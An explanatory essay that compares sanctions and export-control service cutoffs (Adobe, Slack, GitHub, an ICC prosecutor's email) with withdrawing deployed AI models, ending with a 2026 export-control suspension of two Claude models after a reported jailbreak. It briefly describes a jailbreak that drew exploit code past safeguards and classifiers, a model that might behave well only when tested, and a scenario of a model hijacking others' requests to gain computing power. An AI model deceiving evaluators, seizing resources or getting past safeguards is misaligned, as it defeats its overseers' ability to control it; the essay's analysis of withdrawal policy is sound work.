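# What sudden sanctions cutoffs teach about withdrawing deployed AI

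## Sanctions cutoffs, AI withdrawal and three meanings of "reversible"

Whether a deployed AI model can be withdrawn matters because testing before release does not catch every danger. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gives several reasons. Testing tools are still at an early stage. Some failures appear only once a model interacts with other software or faces determined attackers, and a deceptive model might behave well whenever it detects a test. Users also keep finding ways to make a released model more capable, such as connecting it to outside tools. A danger can therefore come to light long after release, when people and products already depend on the model.

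In 2023 developers had little practice at withdrawing a model at that stage. The two examples that O'Brien and colleagues cited, Microsoft's chatbot Tay and Meta's science model Galactica, were shut down after 16 hours and three days, too soon for much to depend on them. Platforms, software firms and payment networks have more experience, having repeatedly dropped users because of sanctions or export controls. Such a cutoff ends a service with little or no notice because of a legal order or legal risk, and it affects people who had arranged their work around the service. The same happened with AI models in June 2026, when a US export-control order led the developer Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. A withdrawal here means ending access to an AI model already in use, for some or all users. The older cutoffs are the closest thing to a body of evidence on how a withdrawal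 might go.

### Sanctions and export controls

Sanctions are legal bans on dealing with named people, organisations, countries or regions. In the United States, the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers dozens of sanctions programmes, which differ a good deal in reach. According to OFAC's *Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026), some programmes target people and companies on a public list with thousands of names. Americans must freeze any property they hold that belongs to these targets, and generally may not do business with them. Other programmes prohibit dealings with a whole country, such as Cuba or North Korea, or with part of a country's economy, such as its defence or financial sector. An unlisted company is also blocked if blocked persons together own half of it or more.

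The Council of the EU, where the governments of the member states meet, adopts the EU's sanctions by unanimous vote, according to its *Sanctions* page. The EU's foreign-policy chief and the European Commission propose the sanctions, and the member states investigate and punish breaches. The rules bind EU nationals, people in the EU and anyone doing business there, according to the European Commission's *What are sanctions (restrictive measures)*.

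Governments usually rely on companies to carry out sanctions, because they cannot themselves close a foreigner's email account or stop a card payment. Sanctions law forbids the people and firms within a government's reach to serve the target, and they end the service. US sanctions bind, among others, citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, everyone on US soil, and US companies, including their foreign branches. OFAC largely lets them choose how to comply, but it can fine a company that did not know it was dealing with a sanctioned person, under a standard called strict liability. In January 2025 the maximum civil penalty under the main sanctions statute was $377,700 per violation.

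An export control is a legal limit on giving goods, software or technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals. It is related to sanctions but legally distinct, and is usually based on what an item is and can do, whereas sanctions are based on the person or country involved. In the US, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the main system for "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The EU has a common list of dual-use items, including electronics, computers and lasers, and national authorities decide on applications from individual exporters. According to EUR-Lex's summary of the regulation, *dual use export controls*, a person who transmits a listed item electronically is also an exporter. An unlisted item can also need a licence if the buyer intends to use it for certain purposes, such as chemical weapons.

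US law goes further with the "deemed export". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) defines releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If an Indian engineer on a temporary visa reads controlled source code at her desk in California, her employer has exported it to India under this rule and may need a licence. The rule does not apply to naturalised citizens or permanent residents of the US, according to the Bureau's *Deemed exports* page. It also excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer executes and that people cannot readily read.

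### Hosted and open-weight models

How far a cutoff can reach an AI model depends on where the model runs. Training produces the model's weights, billions of numbers that, together with its architecture, make up the working system. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run a copy. With a hosted model, the weights stay on computers that the developer or a cloud partner controls, and users send prompts over the internet, so whoever runs the computers can stop access. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run them on their own machines without the developer's involvement. O'Brien and colleagues limit their proposals to models whose access the developer controls, because they regard such restrictions on openly released models as largely unenforceable.

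Many people who use a hosted model never visit its developer's website. They reach it through other firms' products, which connect to the model through an application programming interface (API), a fixed format in which one program sends requests to another. A shop's help page, for example, might forward a customer's question to the model and show the answer under the shop's own name. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, mentions sales platforms, code-management tools and autonomous agents among the products that can contain such a connection, and warns that some of them switch to a developer's newest model automatically. The customer may not know which model is answering, and the developer may find it hard to identify people who reach the model through somebody else's product. When the model stops, every product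 that calls it loses that function unless its maker has a fallback, such as a weaker model, another supplier or a manual process.

US law has not settled whether using a hosted model is an export. Steptoe, another law firm, describes access itself as the export, including access by a foreign national on US soil. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, finds that reading strained because the user never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code, and the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in 2016 that merely potential access to a technology does not release it. The government's best reply is probably that users can distill a model by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. The essay answers that the deemed-export rule exempts object code even though engineers can, with effort, reconstruct source code from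 it. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) raises the possibility that an individual answer might itself be controlled technology if it contains information needed to build a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. He also points out that export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software online.

More recent regulation has focused on hardware. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to export advanced chips to data centres that will supply a significant volume of computing power to companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo. It also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which had put some model weights under export control but which the government never enforced.

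### Five ways to restrict a deployed model

A developer that controls access to a model can restrict it without turning it off. O'Brien and colleagues call the restrictions a developer can impose after release "deployment corrections" and sort them into five kinds, four of which have at least a rough counterpart in sanctions or export controls.

| Deployment correction | Example | Nearest legal counterpart |
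|---|---|---|
| Limits on users | Block a group that has misused the model | Sanctions on listed people and companies |
| Limits on frequency | Cap the number of prompts per hour | The November 2026 rule's threshold for computing power |
| Limits on capabilities | Filter out answers that resemble malware or viral genomes | Export controls on listed technologies |
| Limits on use cases | Forbid use of the model in self-driving cars | Export controls on items meant for chemical or nuclear weapons |
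| Shutdown | Take the model off the market | None that covers every user |

A developer can combine these measures. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, a company discovers that agents built on its model are running a campaign to destabilise a small country. It caps prompts per hour for everyone except customers it has approved in advance, such as emergency services and energy firms, and lifts the cap some months later. The measures also vary in how much they remove. Training a model with human feedback, for example, steers it away from dangerous answers without deleting the underlying ability, so a user who gets round the training may still obtain them. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists deployment corrections among the field's open technical problems, which suggests some caution about how well the milder options would work under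 pressure.

A developer can shut down a model in several ways. It can take the model off the market, cut power to the machines that run it, or decommission the model, which includes destroying its data and systems. It can also declare a moratorium, which keeps the model off until independent reviewers approve its return. All of these stop access, but they leave the developer in very different positions a week later.

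### What "reversible" can mean

People who call an AI deployment reversible may mean any of three things, and a deployment can be reversible in one sense but not in the others.

The narrowest claim is that someone can stop access, which depends on control over weights and computers. The claim holds for a hosted model if any cloud partner with its own copy cooperates, but it mostly fails for an open-weight model. It can also hold for some users and fail for others, because a developer may find it easier to turn a model off entirely than to work out which users belong to a forbidden group.

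A much stronger claim is that the world returns to its earlier state once the model is gone. Controlling access may do little to bring this about. In an example from O'Brien and colleagues, a user has been designing a dangerous pathogen with the model's help, and the developer disables the account. If the design is still only on the user's computer, this may have contained the damage to one person. If the user has already circulated it, restricting the model cannot retrieve it. There is still good reason to act, since tighter limits may prevent the next such design, but they don't undo the harm that prompted the withdrawal. Less dramatic changes also persist. A firm that dismissed its translators when the model arrived does not get them back on the day the model stops.

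The remaining claim is about whether someone can undo the withdrawal itself. Sanctions law has standing procedures for this. OFAC can license otherwise prohibited dealings, either for everyone who meets certain conditions or for a single applicant. Each year it also takes numerous names off its list, for example because the target has changed its conduct or died. The developer of a hosted model can restore service as long as it still has the weights. O'Brien and colleagues want extensive testing before any model returns to service, preferably with outsiders involved, and an extremely high bar for a model that has proved capable of causing a catastrophe.

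This last sense matters most to whoever has to decide on thin evidence. If the developer can undo a withdrawal, a false alarm only interrupts the product rather than ending it, which ought to make early action easier to justify. How much easier depends on what users do in the meantime. If customers have moved to a competitor, restoring the service undoes the withdrawal but doesn't return the world to its earlier state.

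Destroying every copy of a hosted model shows how much the three senses differ. Access ends permanently and nobody can undo the withdrawal, but a pathogen design that a user saved last month is still on their disk. A developer that says it can always switch a model off is claiming only that it can end access.

### Where the comparison is weak

Sanctions put pressure on chosen targets to change their behaviour. OFAC describes the purpose of sanctions this way, and the Council of the EU says much the same of its own measures, adding that they are not punitive. A safety withdrawal is meant to stop a system, for everyone if necessary, rather than to persuade anyone. Most of those who lose access will have done nothing wrong.

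Success therefore means something different in each case. A leaky sanctions cutoff can still achieve much of its purpose, because a ministry that gets around it by paying more for a worse service has still felt the pressure. A withdrawal meant to keep a pathogen-designing model out of everyone's hands may fail if a single competent group retains access. Evidence that sanctions worked on some target is of little use for AI unless we know how complete the cutoff had to be.

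In another respect, the sanctions record probably makes withdrawal look harder than it is. A targeted cutoff leaves the service running for everyone else, so a blocked user can borrow an account or buy through a middleman. A full shutdown of a hosted model leaves no working account to borrow, but it causes the general disruption that sanctions are supposed to avoid. The European Commission describes the EU's measures as targeted and proportionate, with as few unintended consequences as possible. Evidence from targeted cutoffs is therefore likely to overstate how much access would remain after a full shutdown and understate how many bystanders it would hurt.

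Sanctions also depend on sorting customers, which doesn't help when the danger comes from the model itself. In another scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, a language model hijacks other people's requests to gain computing power for a task one user has set. An automatic safeguard cuts off everyone except a short list of essential customers. These customers have done nothing suspicious, but they keep receiving answers to questions they didn't ask until the security team shuts the whole model down.

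Export controls are closer to a safety measure because they start from what a technology can do. But a deemed-export rule still divides people by nationality, so it permits an American who wants to build a weapon and may block a foreign researcher who is trying to make the model safer.

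## How an order becomes a blocked account, and why others are blocked too

A company makes several decisions between receiving a sanctions order and closing an account. Its lawyers decide what the order forbids. Its engineers choose which data will mark a user as forbidden, and a program closes the accounts that match. A user who thinks this is a mistake can appeal, usually to the same company. People whom the order doesn't cover can lose service at any of these steps, and the company often has good reason to let that happen. Lawyers call it over-compliance when a firm tries to avoid legal risk by blocking more people or uses than the law requires.

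### Reading the order: Adobe in Venezuela

On 5 August 2019 President Trump issued Executive Order 13884 to put pressure on Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Two months later Adobe, which makes Photoshop, announced that it would deactivate every account in Venezuela at the end of October. The Hacker News' *I have really bad news for Adobe customers in Venezuela…* (2019) reported that this affected thousands of users and companies.

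The order did not obviously require Adobe to block Venezuelan users. It blocked the property of the Venezuelan government and did not cover business with individual citizens, as Engadget's *Adobe is blocking Venezuelan users to comply with US Executive Order* (2019) pointed out. But in a statement that PetaPixel (2019) printed in full, Adobe took the order to prohibit "almost all transactions and services" between US companies and anyone in Venezuela.

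Part of the explanation may be practical. A firm barred from dealing with a government has to know which of its customers are ministries, state-owned companies or people buying on their behalf, and a form for buying Photoshop does not collect that information. The country on the account is much easier to check, but even that check was sometimes wrong. According to a press report carried by MacSurfer, Adobe wrongly flagged some people outside Venezuela, and its customer-service staff told them to correct the country in their account details.

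Customers had about three weeks' notice, long enough to download their files. At first Adobe also refused refunds, saying the order prevented them. It reversed that decision within days, according to *Adobe to refund Venezuelan users affected by US sanctions* (Thacker, 2019), and exempted Behance, its site for displaying artists' portfolios. The text of the order had not changed, so Adobe must have changed its reading of it or its willingness to take a risk.

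The cutoff barely took effect. Adobe talked to the US government and obtained a licence for all its digital media products in Venezuela, according to Silicon UK's *Adobe Restores Services For Venezuela*. On its help page, Adobe promised to restore any lost access within a week and gave subscribers 90 free days. The government evidently did not object to Venezuelans using Adobe's products, so Adobe could perhaps have asked for a licence in August, before it told customers they were losing their accounts.

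### Guessing where a user is: Slack

Once a company has settled what the order forbids, it needs some way to recognise the people concerned. It seldom knows where a customer lives, so it infers this from whatever data it happens to hold. Each kind of data goes wrong in its own way:

- The address on an account is whatever the user typed, perhaps several years and two countries ago.
- A payment card reveals the country of the bank that issued it, which for an emigrant may be the wrong country.
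- An IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, shows roughly where a device appears to be at that moment. A virtual private network, which routes the connection through another country, changes the answer.
- Ownership can decide whether an unlisted business customer is blocked, and no card or login reveals it. AI developers that exclude Chinese-controlled firms need the same information, and the customer may be the only one who has it.

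Slack, a workplace messaging service, relied mainly on IP addresses when it updated its sanctions system on 19 December 2018, and it began closing accounts at once. In a notice reproduced by SiliconANGLE (2018), Slack told users that it had identified their account as originating from a sanctioned country and was closing it "effective immediately". Boing Boing's *Slack reportedly bans Iranian users, even if they're not in Iran* (2018) quotes a report in The Verge that people had no warning and no time to back up their data. Users in Canada and Belgium were among those who complained, according to Associated Press' *Slack* (2018), and Slack declined to give a total.

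Many of the people affected had Iranian roots, and Boing Boing called the policy racist. Slack denied sorting anyone by ethnicity or nationality, and its *An apology and an update* (2018), published two days after the change, said the company neither collected nor possessed such information. That is probably true, and it is compatible with what users saw. Slack had told reporters that its systems might have detected a connection from an embargoed country, and a visit could be enough to produce one. People with family in Iran visit Iran more often than other people, so a rule based on past connections will disproportionately affect the diaspora even if nobody at the company has thought about ethnicity.

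Suppose 1,000 of a firm's customers live in an embargoed country, and another 5,000 live elsewhere but have logged in from there while travelling. A program that closes every account with a login from that country will block all 1,000 residents. It will also block the 5,000 travellers, whose accounts the firm could lawfully have kept open, so five out of six blocks will be mistakes.

Slack told the National Iranian American Council, an advocacy group, that it had mistakenly deactivated users of Iranian descent living outside Iran, the council reported. By 21 December it had restored most of the accounts it had closed by mistake. It also decided to block connections from embargoed countries instead of closing accounts, so that someone visiting Tehran would lose access to Slack only until they left. This method fits a rule about places much better, and Slack was already collecting the data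 it required.

Some users still had trouble getting back in. In July 2021 a member of the WordPress software project found his Slack account deactivated, apparently because of the sanctions rules. In a support ticket titled *slack block users from Iran*, a volunteer told him that the project's administrators could reactivate other deactivated accounts but not his, and advised him to write to Slack. The people who knew him and could have vouched for where he lived had no say.

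### When an appeal cannot help: GitHub in Iran

An appeal to the company works only if the company has made a factual mistake. In July 2019, GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary that stores and shares programmers' code, restricted private projects and paid accounts in Iran, Syria and Crimea but left public projects open. Its chief executive, Nat Friedman, said at the time that, as GitHub understood the law, the company could not give advance notice. Users it had flagged by mistake could fill in a form to have the restrictions lifted.

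That form could not help a programmer who lived in Tehran, because GitHub had identified her correctly. Only a US government licence for the service could restore her access, and that took about 17 months. GitHub's *Advancing developer freedom* (2021) announced the licence on 5 January 2021. The licence covered individuals and organisations, private and public projects, and free and paid accounts. Friedman wrote that GitHub was reinstating the affected accounts and seeking similar licences for Crimea and Syria, according to Slashdot's *GitHub Secures License To Operate In Iran* (2021).

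The sanctions on Iran stayed in force throughout. Restricting programmers had presumably done little to support them, or the Treasury would have had more reason to refuse. The restrictions may also have done harm. The Center for Human Rights in Iran's *U.S. Government, Companies Can Do More to Promote Internet Freedom in Iran* (2021) argues that when American firms withhold their services, Iranians fall back on domestic tools that the state can monitor and censor. Activists and dissidents, whom US sanctions were not designed to weaken, suffer most.

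Such a licence helps only the firm that obtained it. A smaller company with no sanctions lawyers may find it cheaper to leave Iran blocked than to spend a year or more on an application for customers who bring in little money. The Treasury can avoid this problem by issuing a general licence, which covers all firms. In September 2022, during the protests over the death of Mahsa Amini, it expanded one for internet services in Iran, a step GitHub (2022) welcomed.

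### Why firms block too many people

Slack's mistakes were partly carelessness, but carelessness alone would lead firms both to block accounts they should leave open and to miss accounts they should block. Strict liability gives firms a reason to prefer blocking too many. The US sanctions regulation reprinted in CustomsMobile's *§ 590.701* extends the civil penalties to anyone who causes a violation. Intent matters only for criminal charges, where a person who breaks the rules wilfully can face a fine of up to $1 million, 20 years in prison, or both.

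The maximum civil penalty is either a fixed sum or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, according to another regulation on CustomsMobile. The fixed sum normally rises with inflation every January, but the $377,700 that OFAC set for 2025 still applied in 2026. The White House budget office (OMB) canceled the 2026 adjustment because a government shutdown had left the United States without an official inflation figure for October 2025, as it explained in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*.

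For a firm with many small customers, the fixed sum matters far more than the multiple. A customer who subscribes at $50 a month pays $600 a year. A fine of twice the transaction would be trivial, but the fixed maximum equals about 630 years of that customer's payments. If the firm expected to be fined the maximum, a 1 in 630 chance that the customer was forbidden would make the account not worth keeping.

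OFAC can settle for far less than the maximum penalty, and a firm should expect it to for a small, innocent mistake. But even if the firm expects to pay only a fiftieth of the maximum, roughly $7,500, the account loses money on average once the risk passes 8%. A firm that cared only about money would therefore close the account of a customer it thought 90% likely to be lawful. It could investigate instead, but an hour or two of a compliance lawyer's time can easily cost more than a year's subscription.

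If the firm wrongly blocks someone, it loses much less, just the $600 and possibly some goodwill. The user seldom has much chance of winning a lawsuit, because the terms of service usually let the firm close accounts for legal reasons, and the main US sanctions statute protects firms that act in good faith in reliance on it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that has followed such cases for years, says that in 2013 the rental platform Airbnb removed an Iranian living in Switzerland "without recourse" and reversed the decision after EFF spoke up. Instagram restored at least one account after media criticism.

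Over-compliance can also happen without software. EFF also describes an Apple employee who in 2012 refused to sell a laptop to a customer overheard speaking Persian, treating the language as evidence of where the laptop was going. The State Department had to explain that no US law or policy stopped Apple from selling to people of Iranian descent, or to Iranian citizens, who intended to use the product in the United States.

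These episodes are public because the people affected complained. Sanctioned users whom a firm has missed will keep quiet, so nobody can tell from press reports how often firms block too few people. The main reason to expect firms to block too many is the penalties, and the known cases are consistent with that.

### The prosecutor's email

In the best-known recent case, the person cut off was the intended target of the sanctions. Karim Khan was the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, which tries people for war crimes and other atrocities. President Trump imposed sanctions on him in February 2025, after the Court's judges had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. The order threatened fines and prison for anyone who gave Khan "financial, material, or technological support". *Trump's sanctions on ICC's chief prosecutor have halted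 tribunal's work* (Quell, 2025), published by the Associated Press in May, reported that Khan had lost his email. Court staff told Quell that Microsoft had cancelled his address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider.

Microsoft has given a different account, which has itself varied. In a statement to Danish media on 28 May, Microsoft (2025) said it had been in touch with the Court since February, throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official, and had at no point ceased or suspended its services to the Court. It did not say who disconnected the official. In June, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, repeated that the company had not ended services to the Court, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*.

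Microsoft executive Hugh Milward went further in February 2026, when he told a British parliamentary committee that the decision to cut off Khan was the Court's and "not Microsoft's", and that customers switch their own users on and off (Business and Trade Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). One member objected that Khan would hardly have stopped using the account of his own accord. Microsoft later apologised for an "inaccuracy" in this evidence and asked Parliament to correct it, according to The Register's summary in Ground News' *Microsoft Throws Spox Under the Bus in ICC Email Flap*.

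The correction undercuts the clearest denial that Microsoft closed the account. The company's other claim, that it never suspended the Court as a whole, could be true whoever closed it. Either way, only one man lost his email, because an employer's email system has a separate, named account for each person.

The people around Khan could not easily separate working with the Court from supporting him. Court staff joked that they could not even lend him a pen. Two American human rights organisations stopped working with the Court altogether, Quell reported, and employees at one of them no longer answered emails from Court officials. Khan was then the only person at the Court under these sanctions, but an activist who sends evidence to the prosecutor's office may be supporting the prosecutor, and she can't easily find out in advance whether the US government would agree.

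By August 2026 the sanctions had spread to nine of the Court's 18 judges and both deputy prosecutors, according to Corder's *ICC slams US decision to sanction the court's president* (2026). This time suppliers had some notice. OFAC's *General License No. 12* (2026) gave anyone dealing with the people it had blocked on 18 August until 17 September to wind down those dealings. Some firms left without waiting to see whether the Court itself would be sanctioned. In September the Dutch cloud and email supplier ProcoliX gave up its contracts with the Court, according to the Russian trade site CNews' *Америка бьет по Европе. ИТ-компании рвут связи с Международным уголовным судом* (2026).

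The United States did sanction the whole Court, on 9 October (Anderson, *US sanctions against the ICC*, 2026), but it seems to have exempted much of the Court's software. A licence issued the same day lets American IT firms keep supplying and maintaining that software, with no end date, according to a Dutch newspaper report relayed by the Russian state agency Sputnik (*媒体：国际刑事法院尽管遭受制裁仍能继续与美国IT公司合作*, 2026). If the report is right, American companies could still serve the Court under the sanctions, although a Dutch company had already dropped it for fear of them.

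### How narrow orders become broad cutoffs

| Case | Who was meant | Who was hit | How long restoration took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack, December 2018 | Users in embargoed countries | Those users, and an undisclosed number of people elsewhere, including some of Iranian descent | Two days for most wrongly closed accounts, longer for the rest |
| GitHub, July 2019 | Iran, Syria and Crimea, under US embargoes | Programmers living there, whatever their links to the authorities | About 17 months in Iran; GitHub was still seeking licences for Syria and Crimea in January 2021 |
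| Adobe, October 2019 | The Venezuelan government | Every account in Venezuela, by Adobe's plan, and some users abroad flagged by mistake | About three weeks from announcement to licence, then up to a week for lost access |
| Khan's email, 2025 | One prosecutor | The prosecutor, and a Court that lost the help of outside groups | No reported restoration; he moved to another provider |

A narrow order tends to become a broad cutoff when the supplier cannot tell users apart. Adobe could not easily tell a Venezuelan ministry from a wedding photographer, and it chose to drop both. Slack mistook visitors to sanctioned countries for residents. Microsoft could single out Khan, but others were still affected because people could not separate helping him from helping the institution he worked for. GitHub fits the pattern less well, because the embargoes were already broad and it seems to have applied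 them to roughly the people they covered.

Better data can narrow a cutoff, within limits. Slack's switch from closing accounts to blocking connections spared travellers, but it probably also let in residents who used a virtual private network. To catch those residents, a supplier has to use more evidence, such as cards and old logins, and will then block more people by mistake. Suppliers can be liable even for violations they didn't intend, which pushes them towards blocking too many people. In Venezuela and Iran, service returned because the government permitted it, so suppliers no longer had to work out whom to block.

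Nationality is even harder to establish. An Iranian citizen who has settled in Toronto probably has a Canadian address, bank card and IP address, none of which shows her nationality. Slack could truthfully tell its critics that it knew nothing about its users' nationality. In June 2026 Anthropic received an order that depended on users' nationality, which it had no way to verify, so it turned the two models off for everyone.

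## The 18-day suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both run on the same model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which trusted organisations use Anthropic's models to find and repair flaws in their own software. Fable 5 was the version for everyone else. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offered it to all customers from the first day (AWS, 2026), and GitHub began adding it to Copilot, its programming assistant.

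Anthropic relied on several safeguards to make Fable 5 fit for general sale. It trained the model to decline dangerous requests and added classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block the reply when a request looks like hacking. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that someone who tricked them slightly would usually reach only harmless material. Anthropic also stored prompts and answers for 30 days to investigate misuse. It had warned at launch that probably no model could withstand every jailbreak, or technique for getting past its safeguards.

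The US government knew the release was coming. A source close to Anthropic said the company had notified officials several times and heard no objection, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government had also helped test the safeguards before the launch.

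### From Amazon's report to the order

During launch week, researchers at Amazon tried to get past Fable 5's safeguards. They found a way of prompting the model that led it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, promptly told the company.

Amazon also told the government, apparently without much planning. On Thursday 11 June its chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). The officials encouraged him to take it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those from other companies. At least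 five other firms also called senior officials that evening and the next morning, Axios reported.

Accounts of the Friday differ. Senior officials spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to take Fable 5 down voluntarily, according to a Politico report summarised in NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*. A source at Anthropic told Axios that on a call at 1 pm Washington time, the government gave the company 90 minutes to remove both models because of a "national security threat" and would not say what the threat was. A source familiar with the company told Herrera and Nolan that this warning was unexpected. The two sides may be describing the same conversations, since officials could have spent hours complaining about a jailbreak without mentioning export law.

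Anthropic left the models on, and at 5:21 pm it received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. He ordered the company not to give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model without a licence. The requirement applied "until further notice", according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). Lutnick did not explain why the restriction was necessary, but he cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence and threatened criminal and civil penalties.

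The letter was an "is informed" notice, which, as Harvard Law Review explains, lets the Commerce Department tell a single company that a particular item now needs a licence. The department doesn't have to write an industry-wide rule or announce anything, and the public could read the letter only after Bloomberg published it four days later. Legal commentators cited in *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) believe this was the first time a government had enforced export controls against access to a running AI model. Earlier controls covered chip shipments and transfers of weights.

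### Why everyone lost access

The order covered only foreign nationals, so Americans in the United States could lawfully have kept using Fable 5. Under the deemed-export rule, it also applied to foreigners living in the United States, and Anthropic's own foreign employees had to stop using the models. Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, the company decided it could be sure of complying only by turning both models off for all customers.

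The order applied to foreigners of every nationality, and the shutdown applied to Americans too. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) reproduces the notice in which AWS told its customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions". Some accounts say that only Europeans were cut off, a mistake that may have spread because European politicians reacted so strongly. Fortune (2026) reported within two days that they were calling the shutdown a wake-up call.

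A company with better records might have cut off only foreign users. *Total Recall*, by the technology analysis firm Forrester, suggests that Anthropic could have kept the models on if it had been able to bar foreign users and show that its customers could do the same. The second condition is much harder to meet. Suppose an engineering firm in Chicago has one account and 40 programmers, six of them foreign citizens. Anthropic could check the passport of whoever opened the account but still not know which programmer was using the model. The firm would have to sort its own staff by citizenship, and so would every reseller and every company that builds the model into a product.

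The shutdown was quick. Anthropic posted a notice on its status page at 8:50 pm, according to IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), and users had lost Fable 5 by about 10 pm. GitHub (2026) suspended the model throughout Copilot the same day. At 10:25 pm the reseller APIYI (2026) announced that it was pausing supply because Anthropic and AWS had done so. APIYI bought its access through AWS, and its customers' requests were already returning errors, so it had little choice. This is one advantage of a hosted model for anyone who wants to withdraw it, since resellers can't keep selling access after the provider cuts it off.

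### The dispute over the evidence

The government has never set out its case in full. Most of what the public knows comes from officials who spoke to reporters and from a post on X by David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump. Sacks wrote that when the administration told Anthropic about the jailbreak, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it was not a serious risk and refused to fix it (Albergotti, 2026, *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*). According to a summary of Politico's account by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, officials were "unmoved" by Amodei's arguments because they felt Amazon's findings gave them proof.

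One official told Axios that other companies' models did not pose the same threat because they fell short of the bar Mythos had set. There is some logic in this, since Fable 5 had the same underlying hacking ability as Mythos 5, with safeguards on top. Officials could reasonably treat a gap in those safeguards as serious before anyone knew how large it was.

Albergotti reported that the White House also acted partly on a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that nobody had raised this in the conversations about the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan relay a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency wanted emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. The administration had approved Anthropic's list of 111 trusted organisations that would receive Mythos, and the company later said it had added about 50 more. One of the additions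 was a South Korean telecoms firm that officials suspected of Chinese ties. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a telecoms firm when the government asked.

The worry about China explains the order better than the jailbreak does. A jailbreak works just as well for an American, so barring foreigners would have left American criminals free to use it. But officials may have wanted the models shut off for everyone, as their demand on Friday afternoon suggests, and used export law because it was quick.

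Anthropic argued from the start that the report showed nothing special. On 12 June it said it had seen the technique find a small number of minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It then tested this more thoroughly and published the results on 30 June. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, all found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Anthropic also tested eight models on the one demonstration of an exploit, and all of them reproduced it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the company's models in the test.

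If these results are right, an attacker who wanted what the Amazon researchers had obtained could still have got it from Kimi during the suspension, because a US order to Anthropic could not affect Kimi.

Anthropic designed and ran the retest while it was trying to get its product back, so the results call for some caution, but an outside expert reached a similar view. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. In her view, the researchers had asked the kind of question that software defenders ask every day. Anthropic also says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's own AI testing body, examined both the original and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI is part of the Commerce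 Department, which issued the order, so its favourable view of the original safeguards is awkward for the department, though CAISI may have expressed that view less warmly than Anthropic does.

The retest compares Fable 5 with other models only on what the Amazon researchers got out of it in a few days. A determined group with a month to build on the technique might have got more, and weaker models might not have matched that. Anthropic answers that the technique was narrow and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a whole class of dangerous behaviour.

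On the public evidence, Anthropic was probably right about the report, but officials may not have been wrong to want a pause. On Friday morning they had a warning from a credible company, calls from several others, and a model so new that few people would miss it. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

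But officials could have checked more before they acted. They needed only the report and access to some widely available models to repeat Anthropic's comparison, and a rough version might have taken an afternoon. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, later told a House committee that the decision had not gone through an interagency review and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

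### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. Sacks had written that weekend that the issue "should be easily resolved", but by Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse, Herrera and Nolan reported. According to press accounts, officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many security experts say nobody knows how to build such safeguards for any model.

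The first concession, on 26 June, covered only Mythos 5. In a second letter, Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that he wrote that the talks had "yielded significant progress" and that his department had assessed the risk of diversion, meaning the risk that the model would reach someone other than its approved users.

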